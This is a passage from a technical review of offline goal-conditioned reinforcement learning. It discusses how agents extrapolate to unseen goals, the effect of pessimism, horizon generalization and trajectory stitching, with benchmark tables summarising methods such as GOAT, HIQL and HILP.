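A policy can succeed where a value function fails, because the right action may be a simpler function than the value. If the agent should always cover half the remaining distance, the right action is (g − s)/2. From s = 5, the right actions for the training goals are between −2.5 and −1. Extending that line to g = 8 gives +1.5, which is correct because this function has no bend at g = s.

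With steps of fixed length, a policy trained on the same data moves in the wrong direction, left, when the goal is 8. The correct action for every training goal is now −1, so nothing in the data trains the network to output anything else. It needs training examples of steps in both directions.

The choice of inputs can help a network handle goals outside its training data. Suppose that states range from 0 to 10, goals still range from 0 to 3, and the network receives only the difference g − s. Its training differences run from −10 to 3. Going from 5 to 8 gives the same input as going from 0 to 3, which is in the data. Going from 5 to 50 gives a difference of 45, far outside the data, but continuing the action +1 is still right. This input also helps with the value function, because −|g − s| bends at 0, which is inside the training range. Drift towards the mean would still be a problem, because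 only 15% of these training pairs have the goal on the right, so the average action is −0.7, to the left.

Xu and colleagues tested this principle on physics and path-finding. To predict how objects move under gravity, they gave the network extra features for each pair of objects, computed from relative position, distance and mass. These features added no information, but they left the network with only linear steps to learn, and its predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. The second task was finding the lengths of shortest paths, which goal values measure in the simplest case. A network built to take the minimum over each node's neighbours extrapolated better to new graphs than one that summed over them. In both cases the designers had to know which operation the task required.

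*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version. The method expresses a new input as a training example plus a difference, and combines the two with a bilinear product. It can extrapolate if training covered the example and the difference separately, and if the true function has a suitable product structure. With training goals from 0 to 3, the largest difference between two goals is 3, so the method could extend a policy to goal 6 but not to goal 8. Subtracting one input from another must also be meaningful, which it is for coordinates but generally not for raw images.

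When there are walls, the difference between the goal and the current position no longer determines the correct action. In open space, a goal one metre to the right calls for a step to the right. If a wall stands in between and the door is on the left, the same difference calls for a step to the left. A network then needs the positions themselves as well as their difference, and it has to learn from data where the walls are. The data contain no information about walls in unvisited areas, so two buildings that differ only there would produce the same training set and therefore the same policy, even where the correct actions differ.

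Contact causes a similar problem. Suppose a gripper has learned to push a box to the left from the box's right side. If the new goal is to the right of the box, the difference between the box's position and the goal gives the correct direction for the box. But the gripper must first go around to the box's left side, and continuing the learned pushing motion wouldn't take it there.

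## How much success carries over to goals outside the training region?

Yang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how much success carries over to new goals in 2023. They trained offline agents on goals from one region and tested them on goals from another, first with a point moving in a plane and then with simulated robots. On the robot tasks, the best agent kept 78% of its success rate when it moved from familiar goals to new ones, and the worst kept 36%.

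### A point that learned half a circle

The point starts at the centre of the plane and can move up to one unit along each axis per step. Most of its training trajectories lead to goals on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and a second one of radius 20. For every goal, the correct behaviour is to move straight towards it.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs, for three datasets: 10 clean trajectories, 10 noisy ones and 50 noisy ones. GOAT is the researchers' own method and extends WGCSL.

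| Method | 10 clean, radius 10 | 10 clean, radius 20 | 10 noisy, radius 10 | 10 noisy, radius 20 | 50 noisy, radius 10 | 50 noisy, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 86 | 48 | 94 | 69 | 100 | 92 |
| WGCSL | 82 | 40 | 94 | 53 | 96 | 81 |
| Imitation, relabeled goals (GCSL) | 72 | 3 | 66 | 12 | 98 | 33 |
| Imitation, original goals | 67 | 45 | 29 | 6 | 57 | 10 |
| CQL+HER | 39 | 1 | 52 | 16 | 84 | 75 |
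| DDPG+HER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 16 |

The smaller circle has both familiar and new goals. If the test goals are evenly spread, an agent that reaches every goal in the upper half and none in the lower half scores 50%. The goals on the larger circle are all new and twice as far away as the typical training goal.

The methods failed in different ways. DDPG+HER overestimated the value of untried actions, so it avoided the recorded actions and followed odd paths. With clean data, CQL+HER's trajectories stayed in the upper half of the plane. Imitation on the original goals worked fairly well with clean data but copied the noise in the other datasets. WGCSL and GOAT headed for goals in every direction, and GOAT's paths in the lower half varied less.

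Noise in the data helped most methods. With 10 noisy trajectories instead of 10 clean ones, GOAT's success on the larger circle rose from 48% to 69%, and WGCSL's rose from 40% to 53%. This is probably because noisy trajectories sometimes move down, and relabeling turns that movement into an example of reaching a lower goal. The success rate of imitation that kept the original goals fell from 45% to 6%.

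This task suits extrapolation unusually well because it has no obstacles and the right action depends only on the difference between the goal and the current position. Moving objects with a robot is a harder test.

### Twenty-six robot tasks

The benchmark has nine datasets, each with one task on familiar goals and one or three on OOD goals, for a total of 17 OOD tasks. A simulated arm reaches for a point, pushes a box, picks it up, or slides a puck to a target, and in one group of tasks a robotic hand moves its fingers into position. Yang and colleagues collected the data by running an agent that had already learned the task online, usually adding noise to its movements and replacing 30% of its actions with random ones. They kept only trajectories that stayed within the training region, such as the right side of the table. The datasets range from 200 trajectories for reaching to 20,000 for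 sliding, and each trajectory has 50 steps. They tested every agent on 200 random goals per task and averaged the results over five training runs.

GoFAR and MARWIL+HER use weighted imitation, but GoFAR doesn't relabel goals. MSG+HER trains several value networks and lowers its estimates where they disagree. IQL+HER adds goal relabeling to the single-task expectile method from the first section. The last column is the OOD rate divided by the familiar rate.

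| Method | Familiar tasks (%) | OOD tasks (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 | 78% |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 | 75% |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 | 70% |
| IQL+HER | 89.3 | 60.0 | 67% |
| MARWIL+HER | 88.5 | 53.1 | 60% |
| CQL+HER | 68.7 | 46.5 | 68% |
| MSG+HER | 68.5 | 43.1 | 63% |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 | 49% |
| Imitation, relabeled goals (GCSL) | 62.3 | 28.8 | 46% |
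| DDPG+HER | 44.6 | 23.7 | 53% |
| Imitation, original goals | 59.5 | 21.7 | 36% |

The share of its success that a method keeps outside the training region can make a weak method look good. DDPG+HER keeps a larger share than GoFAR, but only because it fails at more than half of the familiar tasks.

Success on training goals is a poor predictor of success on new ones. In one group of tasks, a robot arm was trained to lift a box to low targets and then tested on high ones. Eight methods reached at least 95% of the low targets, but their success on the high targets ranged from 8% for GoFAR to 78% for GOAT with expectile regression.

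Four of the 17 OOD tasks have an unfamiliar start but a familiar goal. The next table averages over the four groups that contain these tasks, to separate the effect of new starts from that of new goals.

| Method | Both familiar (%) | New start only (%) | New goal only (%) | Both new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 93 | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| WGCSL | 88 | 69 | 64 | 55 |
| CQL+HER | 68 | 47 | 49 | 42 |
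| GoFAR | 77 | 57 | 36 | 27 |
| Imitation, original goals | 65 | 38 | 18 | 18 |

For every method here except CQL+HER, a new goal reduced success more than a new start did. The difference is largest for plain imitation and GoFAR, the two methods that don't relabel goals.

Longer distances cannot explain all of the loss. Pushing a box between two places on the left is roughly a mirror image of the same task on the right, so it should be about as hard. Yet WGCSL's success fell from 93% on the right to 48% on the left. In the picking tasks, the same change lowered it only from 94% to 87%. Pushing may transfer less well because the gripper must first get to the correct side of the box, whereas a held box moves with the gripper.

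### Easy and hard transfers

Success at reaching carried over almost completely for GOAT and WGCSL. After training on 200 trajectories from the right side only, GOAT reached 99% of points on the left and WGCSL 98%. CQL+HER reached 94.5%, although in the point task with clean data it had stayed in the trained half of the plane. Imitation on the original goals still fell from 92% to 30%.

In the sliding tasks, the arm must hit a puck so that it stops on the target. GOAT succeeded on 77% of near targets and 29% of far ones. IQL+HER did best on near targets, at 80%, but succeeded on only 7% of far ones. Both forms of plain imitation failed on all the far targets. A farther target needs a harder hit, and the arm cannot correct the puck's path afterwards.

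With the robotic hand, GOAT's success rate fell from 72% on familiar goals to 38% on unfamiliar ones, and CQL+HER almost never succeeded even on familiar goals. Because the hand has so many joints, Yang and colleagues didn't divide its dataset and instead tested goals on a different scale, so these results are not a strict test of a withheld region.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between free movement and contact in a different kind of agent, one that plans using a model trained to predict the effects of actions. It tested these agents on goals not pursued in the training data. For example, an agent whose model had learned from trajectories of pushing a block had to steer around the block. Each new task used positions and actions that were individually familiar but rarely occurred together in training. To rule out errors in vision, the researchers gave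 some models the true positions of all objects.

With true positions, planning success stayed the same or improved on tasks with only free movement. On tasks that required contact, success fell consistently, and the models' prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Free movement usually allows more routes to a goal than contact tasks do, so a plan can work even if the prediction is somewhat wrong. These agents are planners, not goal-conditioned policies, but the result supports the view that the physics of the task matters as much as how far the goal lies from the data.

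Yang and colleagues also mapped which goals an agent could reach from one fixed start. GOAT's successes covered the largest area, CQL+HER's stayed mostly within the training region, and GCSL's had gaps even there. CQL+HER looks more confined on its map than in its averages. When the starts also varied, it pushed the box to 46% of the goals on the untrained side.

### Which components helped

Yang and colleagues started with plain imitation and added one component at a time until they arrived at GOAT. The table lists their results on out-of-distribution (OOD) goals next to those on familiar goals.

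| Method after adding | Familiar tasks (%) | OOD tasks (%) | Change on OOD tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation on original goals) | 59.5 | 21.7 | |
| Relabeled goals | 62.3 | 28.8 | +7.1 |
| Advantage weights | 88.5 | 53.1 | +24.3 |
| A threshold on the advantage | 88.1 | 62.1 | +9.0 |
| Five value networks and uncertainty weights | 90.3 | 67.9 | +5.8 |
| Expectile regression | 91.2 | 70.9 | +3.0 |

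Advantage weights gave the largest gain, but they helped just as much on familiar goals. The agent became better at its task in general, and this carried over to new goals. The threshold added 9 points on OOD tasks and nothing on familiar ones. It is meant to stop the agent from averaging several routes to a goal, and such averaging may work well enough for familiar goals but fail on new ones.

The uncertainty weights account for 4.5 of the 5.8 points in the fifth row. They are larger for pairs of state and goal on which the five value networks disagree. In practice, this favoured examples with distant goals and examples that the policy still predicted badly. The original WGCSL instead favours nearby goals, a feature the researchers had switched off for the benchmark. When they restored it, OOD success fell from 62.1% to 59.5%, while success on familiar goals rose slightly.

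Success on OOD goals also depends on what the value networks learn. When GOAT learned V(s, g) instead of Q(s, a, g), its success fell by only 2.5 percentage points on familiar goals but by 16.5 on OOD goals, to 51.4%. The exception was the robotic hand, where the researchers got their best result with V and a different weighting formula.

GOAT's smaller gains are less certain than its overall lead. The researchers chose the expectile and the strength of the uncertainty weights separately for each group of tasks. They picked the weight strength from four settings and reported that the best one was unstable. Some of the smaller gains may therefore come from choosing settings that happened to suit each test. GOAT's success rate on OOD tasks was 64.0% with two value networks and 67.9% with five, both higher than WGCSL's.

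### Does pessimism block generalization?

Yang and colleagues concluded that pessimism keeps agents from reaching unseen goals. This is plausible because if every recorded trajectory goes up, a pessimistic method such as CQL gives the downward action a low value for every training goal, and the network may carry that low value over to a new goal that requires moving down.

However, pessimism helped on their own benchmark. Adding CQL's penalty to DDPG+HER raised OOD success from 23.7% to 46.5%, and the share of success that carried over from 53% to 68%. CQL+HER also beat GoFAR, which has no such penalty, on OOD tasks. On the 13 tasks with new goals, the gap widens to 46% against 35%. The GoFAR comparison isolates the penalty's effect less well, because GoFAR also doesn't relabel goals, and adding relabeling greatly improved its OOD results.

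The amount of pessimism affects success. In the point task with 50 noisy trajectories, CQL+HER's success on the larger circle was 46% with the weakest penalty, 75% with a moderate one, and 21% with the strongest. With 10 clean trajectories, it never exceeded 9%, so no penalty setting made up for the missing data.

MSG+HER provides the best evidence for the researchers' view. Its success rate on familiar goals rose with each increase in pessimism, from 60.1% at the lowest of four settings to 69.9% at the highest. Success on out-of-distribution (OOD) goals rose from 41.0% to 43.1% over the first three settings, but the last increase lowered it to 39.4%, a drop of only about 4 points.

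Strong pessimism can also reduce success when the goals aren't new. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied CQL's penalty on a two-cube task with OGBench's standard goals. As the penalty increased, success also rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to a very strong penalty lowering all values together, until the agent can no longer tell good actions from bad ones.

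GOAT itself includes some pessimism. Its expectile regression uses κ = 0.1 or 0.3, which lowers value estimates, whereas the methods in the first section use a high κ to raise them. With two outcomes worth −4 and −10, a κ of 0.1 gives an estimate of −9.4. Expectile regression with a low κ added 3 points to OOD success for both GOAT and WGCSL, and WGCSL improved as κ decreased. Adding CQL's penalty to WGCSL did not help, so the form of the pessimism seems to matter as well as its strength.

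Many tasks have a symmetry, meaning that if you rotate the whole scene, the best action stays the same or rotates with it. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that learns from pessimistic values will still act optimally in new situations, however extreme the pessimism, as long as the pessimism respects the symmetry. It also proves that mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry can generalize worse than extreme pessimism. Both proofs assume an infinitely wide network, and the first also requires the best action's value to exceed the others by a large enough margin.

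The researchers tested this with a two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder sat at one of four points on the circle during training and could be anywhere on it in the test. They trained an ordinary network to reproduce values that were too low by up to a chosen amount. The table shows the average test return, which is about 1 at best.

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
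|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

In the bottom row, asymmetric pessimism also ruined performance at the four training positions, where the return fell to 0.51, so that result is not purely a failure to generalize. The new positions also lie between the training positions rather than in a region withheld from training.

Even so, their account fits the point task. The correct behaviour there treats up and down alike, but the data go mostly up, so a penalty on unrecorded actions penalises moving down more than moving up. That would explain why CQL+HER did badly with clean trajectories and much better with noisy ones that covered more directions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the point task.

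An agent can also be kept close to its data without making its values pessimistic. Lin and colleagues trained one network purely by imitation to propose several actions, and a separately trained value network chose among them. With IQL's value network, average success over 30 OGBench tasks rose from 47.9% to 68.5%, and even an ordinary value network with no pessimism worked well. These tasks used standard benchmark goals. For a goal in a new region, the imitation network might not propose the right action, and then the value network could not choose it.

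### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues supported their design with a mathematical bound on how much worse a policy can be than an expert. In simplified form:

expert's return − policy's return ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · ( imitation error + expert gap + shift + sampling error )

R is the largest possible reward. The imitation error measures how far the policy is from the weighted data it copies, and the expert gap measures how far those data are from a true expert. The shift is the difference between the training and test distributions of state-goal pairs, ranging from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

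When test goals come from a withheld region, the two distributions don't overlap and the shift is 2. The experiments used γ = 0.98 and rewards of at most 1, so the factor multiplying the shift is 2 / 0.02² = 5,000 and the bound is at least 10,000. But no policy can collect a discounted return above 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the true difference can't exceed 50 either. Even if every other term were zero, the bound would be informative only for a shift below 0.01, which means the two distributions differ in less than 0.5% of their probability.

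The bound still identifies sensible things to improve, and the experiments support several of them. But it cannot explain why GOAT reached 99% of the points on the untrained side in the reaching task, because it is also consistent with complete failure there. The explanation has to come from how networks extrapolate and from the structure of the task, which the bound doesn't include.

GOAT's uncertainty weights are based on a second theorem, which states that if the test distribution is unknown, the training distribution with the smallest worst-case shift is uniform over all state-goal pairs. GOAT therefore gives more weight to rare examples to bring its data closer to uniform.

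Reweighting cannot add goals that are missing from the data. If the data contain no goals on the left side of the table, no choice of weights can produce the uniform distribution in the theorem, and a test on the left still has a shift of 2. Even uniform data would leave the bound too loose to be useful. If the test goals could all fall within one quarter of the space, the worst-case shift would be 1.5 and the bound 7,500. The gain of 4.5 points from uncertainty weights must therefore come from better use of recorded examples, such as the distant goals that the weights favour.

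A uniform distribution may not be the best target, either. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) makes the opposite change, replacing uniformly sampled training tasks with tasks drawn from a distribution learned from the recorded behaviour, and reports better results on new tasks. Uniform sampling can waste training on goals that are trivial, redundant or unreachable. The two results may be compatible, because GOAT only reweights goals that were reached in the data, which avoids most of that waste.

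Transforming the data using a known symmetry adds new examples, which reweighting cannot do. Weltevrede and colleagues gave an IQL agent expert data from a single shoulder position, and its average test return around the circle was 0.49. When they also trained the policy on copies of the data rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the return rose to 0.94. With poor data, the best approach was to add a training term that penalized the policy for giving different outputs for the original and rotated scenes. This raised the return from 0.32 to 0.85, compared with 0.61 for rotated copies alone. Both approaches require knowing the symmetry in advance, and a wall or an off-centre obstacle would break that symmetry.

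### Goals made of familiar parts

Sometimes a goal is new to an agent, but the agent has seen each of its parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small grid world with four coloured rooms. The agent received each goal as a two-digit code, with 00 for the green room, 10 for the blue one and 01 for the orange one. They withheld the code 11, for the magenta room, until the test. The agent still learned to go there, although training was slower and less stable than when all four rooms served as goals.

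This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers withheld only one goal and its code completes a simple pattern. Suppose the rooms are at the corners of a square and the agent learns how each digit shifts its destination. If a 1 in the first position means right and a 1 in the second means up, 11 leads to the correct corner. If the codes were assigned to the rooms differently, adding the two shifts could lead outside the square. The researchers saw a similar result in a navigation task, where an agent that had learned to find a red square, a red circle and a blue square could also find a blue circle.

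Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, tested larger changes in the goals. Their agents trained on goals with at most two blocks to stack, one door to unlock or one pedestrian in a traffic scene, and were tested on goals with five blocks, two doors or two pedestrians. Their method, GRADER, learns which parts of the state affect which others, and plans with a model that ignores all other connections. The table compares average scores on goals like those in training and on the larger ones. PETS is a standard planner that uses a learned model, and the second row is GRADER with every possible connection switched on.

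| Method | Blocks | Doors | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADER | 96 → 94 | 64 → 82 | 92 → 85 |
| GRADER, all connections | 93 → 76 | 64 → 54 | 70 → 42 |
| PETS | 97 → 74 | 60 → 28 | 52 → 37 |

The three methods scored about the same with two blocks and differed noticeably only on the larger goals. A new type of goal can also be easier, as when GRADER scored higher with two doors than with one, so a change in score doesn't measure generalization alone.

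In another test, the key and the door were always in the same row during training and in random places afterwards. GRADER's score fell from 64 to 61, while the score of the version with all connections fell from 64 to 18. That version had apparently learned to rely on a coincidence in its training goals. Ding and colleagues designed these environments and gave the agents a ready-made list of objects and their properties. They also note that GRADER does not scale well as that list grows, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain for an agent that works from images.

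## Do agents reach distant goals and new pairs of start and goal?

A robot trained to reach every spot within each of two rooms can still fail to get from one room to the other. When researchers withheld a region from training, the goals were new. But an agent can also face a familiar start and goal that no training trajectory connects, or a goal farther away than any it trained on. It then has to stitch, which means combining parts of different training trajectories. Some agents do this reliably and others almost never, and researchers disagree about why.

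### Why imitation does not guarantee stitching

Imitation with relabeling trains a policy only on pairs of a state and a later state from the same trajectory. Ghugare and colleagues proved that even unlimited data can leave out some of the pairs an agent needs, such as state 2 with goal 4 in their five-state example.

Supervised learning guarantees good predictions only for inputs from the training distribution. A network could fit an infinite dataset perfectly and still output any action for state 2 and goal 4, because the training data never pairs them. Temporal-difference learning can pass the value of goal 4 back from state 3 to state 2 if it also draws goals from other trajectories.

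To test the argument, Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in six mazes, three for a moving point and three for a four-legged "ant" robot. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of the maze, and the test required trips between regions. They trained two imitation methods, one with an ordinary network (RvS) and one with a transformer that also receives the recent history, and both struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped the transformer, and extra layers didn't help either.

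What did help was a way of creating the missing pairs:

1. Sort all states in the dataset into groups of similar states.
2. Take a training example with state s, action a and goal g.
3. Pick another state w from the same group as g.
4. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's own trajectory.

In the two-room building, g might be the doorway and w a doorway state from a recording of the right-hand room. The new goal is then a spot in that room, and the recorded action is still correct because the route there leads through the doorway. This augmentation improved RvS on five of the six mazes and on all four image-based tasks.

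Each replacement covers only one switch between trajectories. It also relies on similar states being only a few steps apart. But two points on either side of a wall may fall into the same group, and the new example would then teach the agent to walk into the wall.

### Two rooms and a door

Sobal and colleagues compared six methods on 23 datasets from two navigation worlds. In the two-room world, a point has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a random location in the other room. Two of the methods are imitation (GCBC) and GCIQL. The other four work as follows:

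- Contrastive RL (CRL) learns embeddings that place a state and action close to the states that followed them and far from states in other trajectories. It estimates where the recorded behaviour tends to lead, without bootstrapping.
- HIQL trains two policies from one value function. The first picks a subgoal and the second acts to reach it.
- HILP learns an embedding in which distance matches the number of steps between states. Its policy learns to move in any given direction of that embedding.
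- PLDM is a latent planner.

The researchers then removed every trajectory that passed through the door, keeping the total at 3 million steps. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Method | Ordinary data (%) | No trajectory through the door (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
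| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

The collapse of imitation fits Ghugare and colleagues' argument. The results for GCIQL and HIQL are more surprising, since both use bootstrapping. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the policy fails because it was trained only on goals in the agent's current room. A goal in the other room is therefore outside its training data, however accurate the values are. The values may also be wrong. If no recording crosses the doorway, the recordings from the two rooms may share no state through which bootstrapping could connect them.

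HILP's policy receives the current state and the direction from it to the goal in the embedding, rather than the goal itself. Because the policy was trained to follow directions within each room, a combination of state and direction can resemble the training data even when the combination of state and goal does not. The embedding must still place the two rooms correctly relative to each other, though no single trajectory shows their relative position. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the structure of the embedding explains why HILP is an exception, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

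Similarly, when episodes lasted only 16 steps, the four goal-conditioned methods failed, while HILP still did well and PLDM could chain its short-range predictions into a longer plan. Training on random movement, which rarely takes the agent far, also hurt the goal-conditioned methods most. PLDM needed the least data, reaching nearly 50% success with a few thousand steps, and HILP needed the most.

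HILP lost its advantage when the maze changed. In the second world, a point with momentum moves through mazes seen from above. Every method reached 100% on a single fixed layout. On layouts absent from training, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even when trained on just five layouts. This is probably because moving a wall changes how many steps apart places are, which can make HILP's directions wrong. PLDM learns to predict what happens when the point hits a wall, which is the same in every maze.

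PLDM also did better than HILP at a task neither had trained for, escaping from a pursuer. The researchers only had to reverse the planner's objective so that the agent moved away from the pursuer. But planning made PLDM about 100 times slower to evaluate than the other methods. All of these environments are also simple, and Sobal and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to physical robots.

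### From near goals to far ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) defines what it means for a policy's skill at near goals to extend to distant ones, which would make distant goals less of a problem. A policy generalizes over the horizon if acting optimally for every start and goal less than a distance c apart implies acting optimally for every pair, however far apart.

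They link this to planning invariance. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on the way from s to g. A planning-invariant policy takes the same action whether it receives the waypoint or the final goal:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which a policy is optimal. Suppose a policy acts optimally for all goals up to 10 steps away. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint 10 steps along the shortest route, and the policy already takes the best action towards that waypoint. Planning invariance means it takes the same action towards the goal, so it is also optimal for goals up to 20 steps away. The same argument extends this to 40 steps, 80 steps and beyond.

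A policy can have this property without running a planner. Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric, a distance that may differ between the outward and return trips but always satisfies the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A policy that minimizes a distance satisfying the triangle inequality can provably be invariant to a planner that uses the same distance. Some networks, including QRL's, have the triangle inequality built in.

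The proof also assumes that the policy succeeds at nearby goals everywhere. Sobal and colleagues' data without door crossings violate this assumption because they lack even short trips through the doorway. Their 16-step trajectories could satisfy it if some pass through the doorway.

The triangle inequality alone does not make a learned distance correct. A network that counts steps correctly up to 10 and outputs 10 for anything farther satisfies the inequality, but an agent 50 steps from its goal would not be able to use it to work out which way to move.

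Real policies lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of success that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive RL with a plain distance between embeddings and about 0.8 for CMD-1, which uses a quasimetric network. After four doublings, those values would leave 6% and 41% of the original success rate.

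The researchers also add up success over all distances and call the total the policy's reach. In units of the distance it has mastered, a policy's reach is

1 + η / (1 − 2η)

for η below 0.5, and infinite from 0.5 upwards. With η = 0.1 it is only 1.125. An infinite reach sounds better than it is, since a policy with η = 0.5 still misses 94% of goals at 16 times that distance.

As the theory predicts, the policies that gained least from extra waypoints also retained the most success on more distant goals. A random policy was the exception. It is perfectly planning-invariant, because it ignores its goal and so waypoints don't affect it, but it was already poor at reaching near goals.

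In a harder test, the researchers trained an ant robot on goals at most 10 metres away and then tested it on more distant ones. Both the learning method and the form of the value function affected how much of its success the robot kept, and no method generalized perfectly. CMD-1 also kept more of its success than contrastive RL in tests with goals up to 50 metres away, both in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid robot.

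### Training on distant goals can weaken near ones

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that training a policy directly on distant goals can make it worse at reaching near ones. Distant tasks are harder anyway, so to isolate the effect of the training goals, the researchers gave each policy a perfect planner that always supplied a correct subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead. They kept the tasks and the subgoal distance the same and varied only the goals used in training.

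Imitation performed much worse when it was trained on more distant goals, even though every subgoal in the test was near. Performance dropped less for methods that used a value function, and the size of the drop depended on how they derived the policy. Adding unrelated states to the training goals hurt every method.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S), which measures how much knowing the goal helps predict the next action when the state is already known. They prove that, for relabeled goals, this quantity never increases as the goal moves further into the future, provided the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state.

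For example, suppose an arm moves three cubes to fixed places in random order. A goal recorded just after the first move shows which cube went first, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A goal recorded after all three moves looks the same for all six orders, so it gives 0 bits. A network trained by imitation mostly on such goals can fit its data well while largely ignoring the goal. A value function adds information by rating some actions above others, but the differences between its ratings also shrink as the goal gets farther away.

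The researchers then measured how strongly each policy's action changed when they slightly altered the goal or the state. Training on more distant goals made policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state. This was true at every distance, including for near goals.

To reduce failures on distant goals, Sobolev bootstrapping trains a teacher policy only on near goals. A student policy for distant goals then copies the teacher's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. Copying both, rather than the actions alone, raised success from 40% to 57% on OGBench's two-cube task and from 4% to 30% on its three-cube task. When only one of the three cubes had to move, success rose from 18% to 74%. The gains on cubes support the view that some of the failures occur because the policy loses sensitivity to the state. In the mazes, some of the improvement may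 come from a different network architecture.

### Value learning, architecture or data

Park and colleagues designed OGBench's "stitch" datasets to test how well agents can join trajectories. Each trajectory spans at most four maze cells, and an agent may need to join up to eight trajectories. The table compares these short trajectories with OGBench's ordinary long ones. The ant and the point are in a large maze, and the humanoid is in a medium one.

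| Method | Ant, long (%) | Ant, short (%) | Point, long (%) | Point, short (%) | Humanoid, long (%) | Humanoid, short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 24 | 3 | 29 | 7 | 8 | 29 |
| GCIVL | 16 | 18 | 45 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 7 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 12 |
| QRL | 75 | 18 | 86 | 84 | 21 | 18 |
| CRL | 83 | 11 | 39 | 0 | 60 | 36 |
| HIQL | 91 | 67 | 58 | 13 | 89 | 88 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods that learn the best possible value, such as HIQL, stitch better than CRL, which learns the value of the recorded behaviour. For example, with an ant that works from images in the large maze, CRL scored 84% to HIQL's 53% on long trajectories, but 11% to HIQL's 28% on short ones.

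The table suggests that value learning only partly explains which agents succeed. GCIVL and GCIQL are also designed to estimate the best possible value, but with short trajectories they did about as badly as CRL in the ant maze. HIQL uses the same kind of value function as GCIVL and differs mainly in its two-level policy, which raised success in that maze from 18% to 67%.

Subgoals help because a single policy has little signal for choosing actions when the goal is distant. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, note that discounting and accumulated errors shrink the difference in value between good and bad actions. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, stepping towards a goal 10 steps away is worth 1.82 more than stepping away from it. For a goal 500 steps away, the difference is 0.013, which a small error in the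 value network can reverse. Comparing a subgoal 25 steps closer with one 25 steps farther away raises the difference to 0.33. Choi and colleagues' method generates several subgoals, from the farthest to the nearest, before choosing an action.

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that generates subgoals with a diffusion model and beats single-level policies on most stitch datasets. HIQL still did better than the planner in some ant and humanoid mazes, probably because bootstrapping carries information from one trajectory to another. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports better results than HIQL and CRL on the harder stitch datasets. In the original benchmark, almost every method did poorly in the largest mazes. With short trajectories, no method exceeded 3% success in those mazes with the ant or the humanoid,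 although QRL reached 50% with the point agent.

In the humanoid maze, imitation improved from 8% to 29% with short trajectories. The informational curse may explain this, since shortening trajectories also removes the distant training goals.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of value-learning methods in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They test temporal-difference methods against Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what actually followed in a trajectory and never bootstrap. In one test, an agent trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid then had to move them to the opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference method was nearly perfect and the Monte Carlo methods did far worse. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method fell to 0% too. An agent that takes one box to the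 final quarter too early creates an arrangement it never saw in training.

In another test, the agent trained with one of three boxes always in place, then had to move all three. It could do this without leaving familiar states. Most of the Monte Carlo methods now stitched well too, with only a small drop from training to test. Larger value networks narrowed the drop for both kinds of method. A quasimetric network lowered success. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the task, because every trip on their grid takes the same number of steps in both directions, so using a distance that allows for asymmetry doesn't help.

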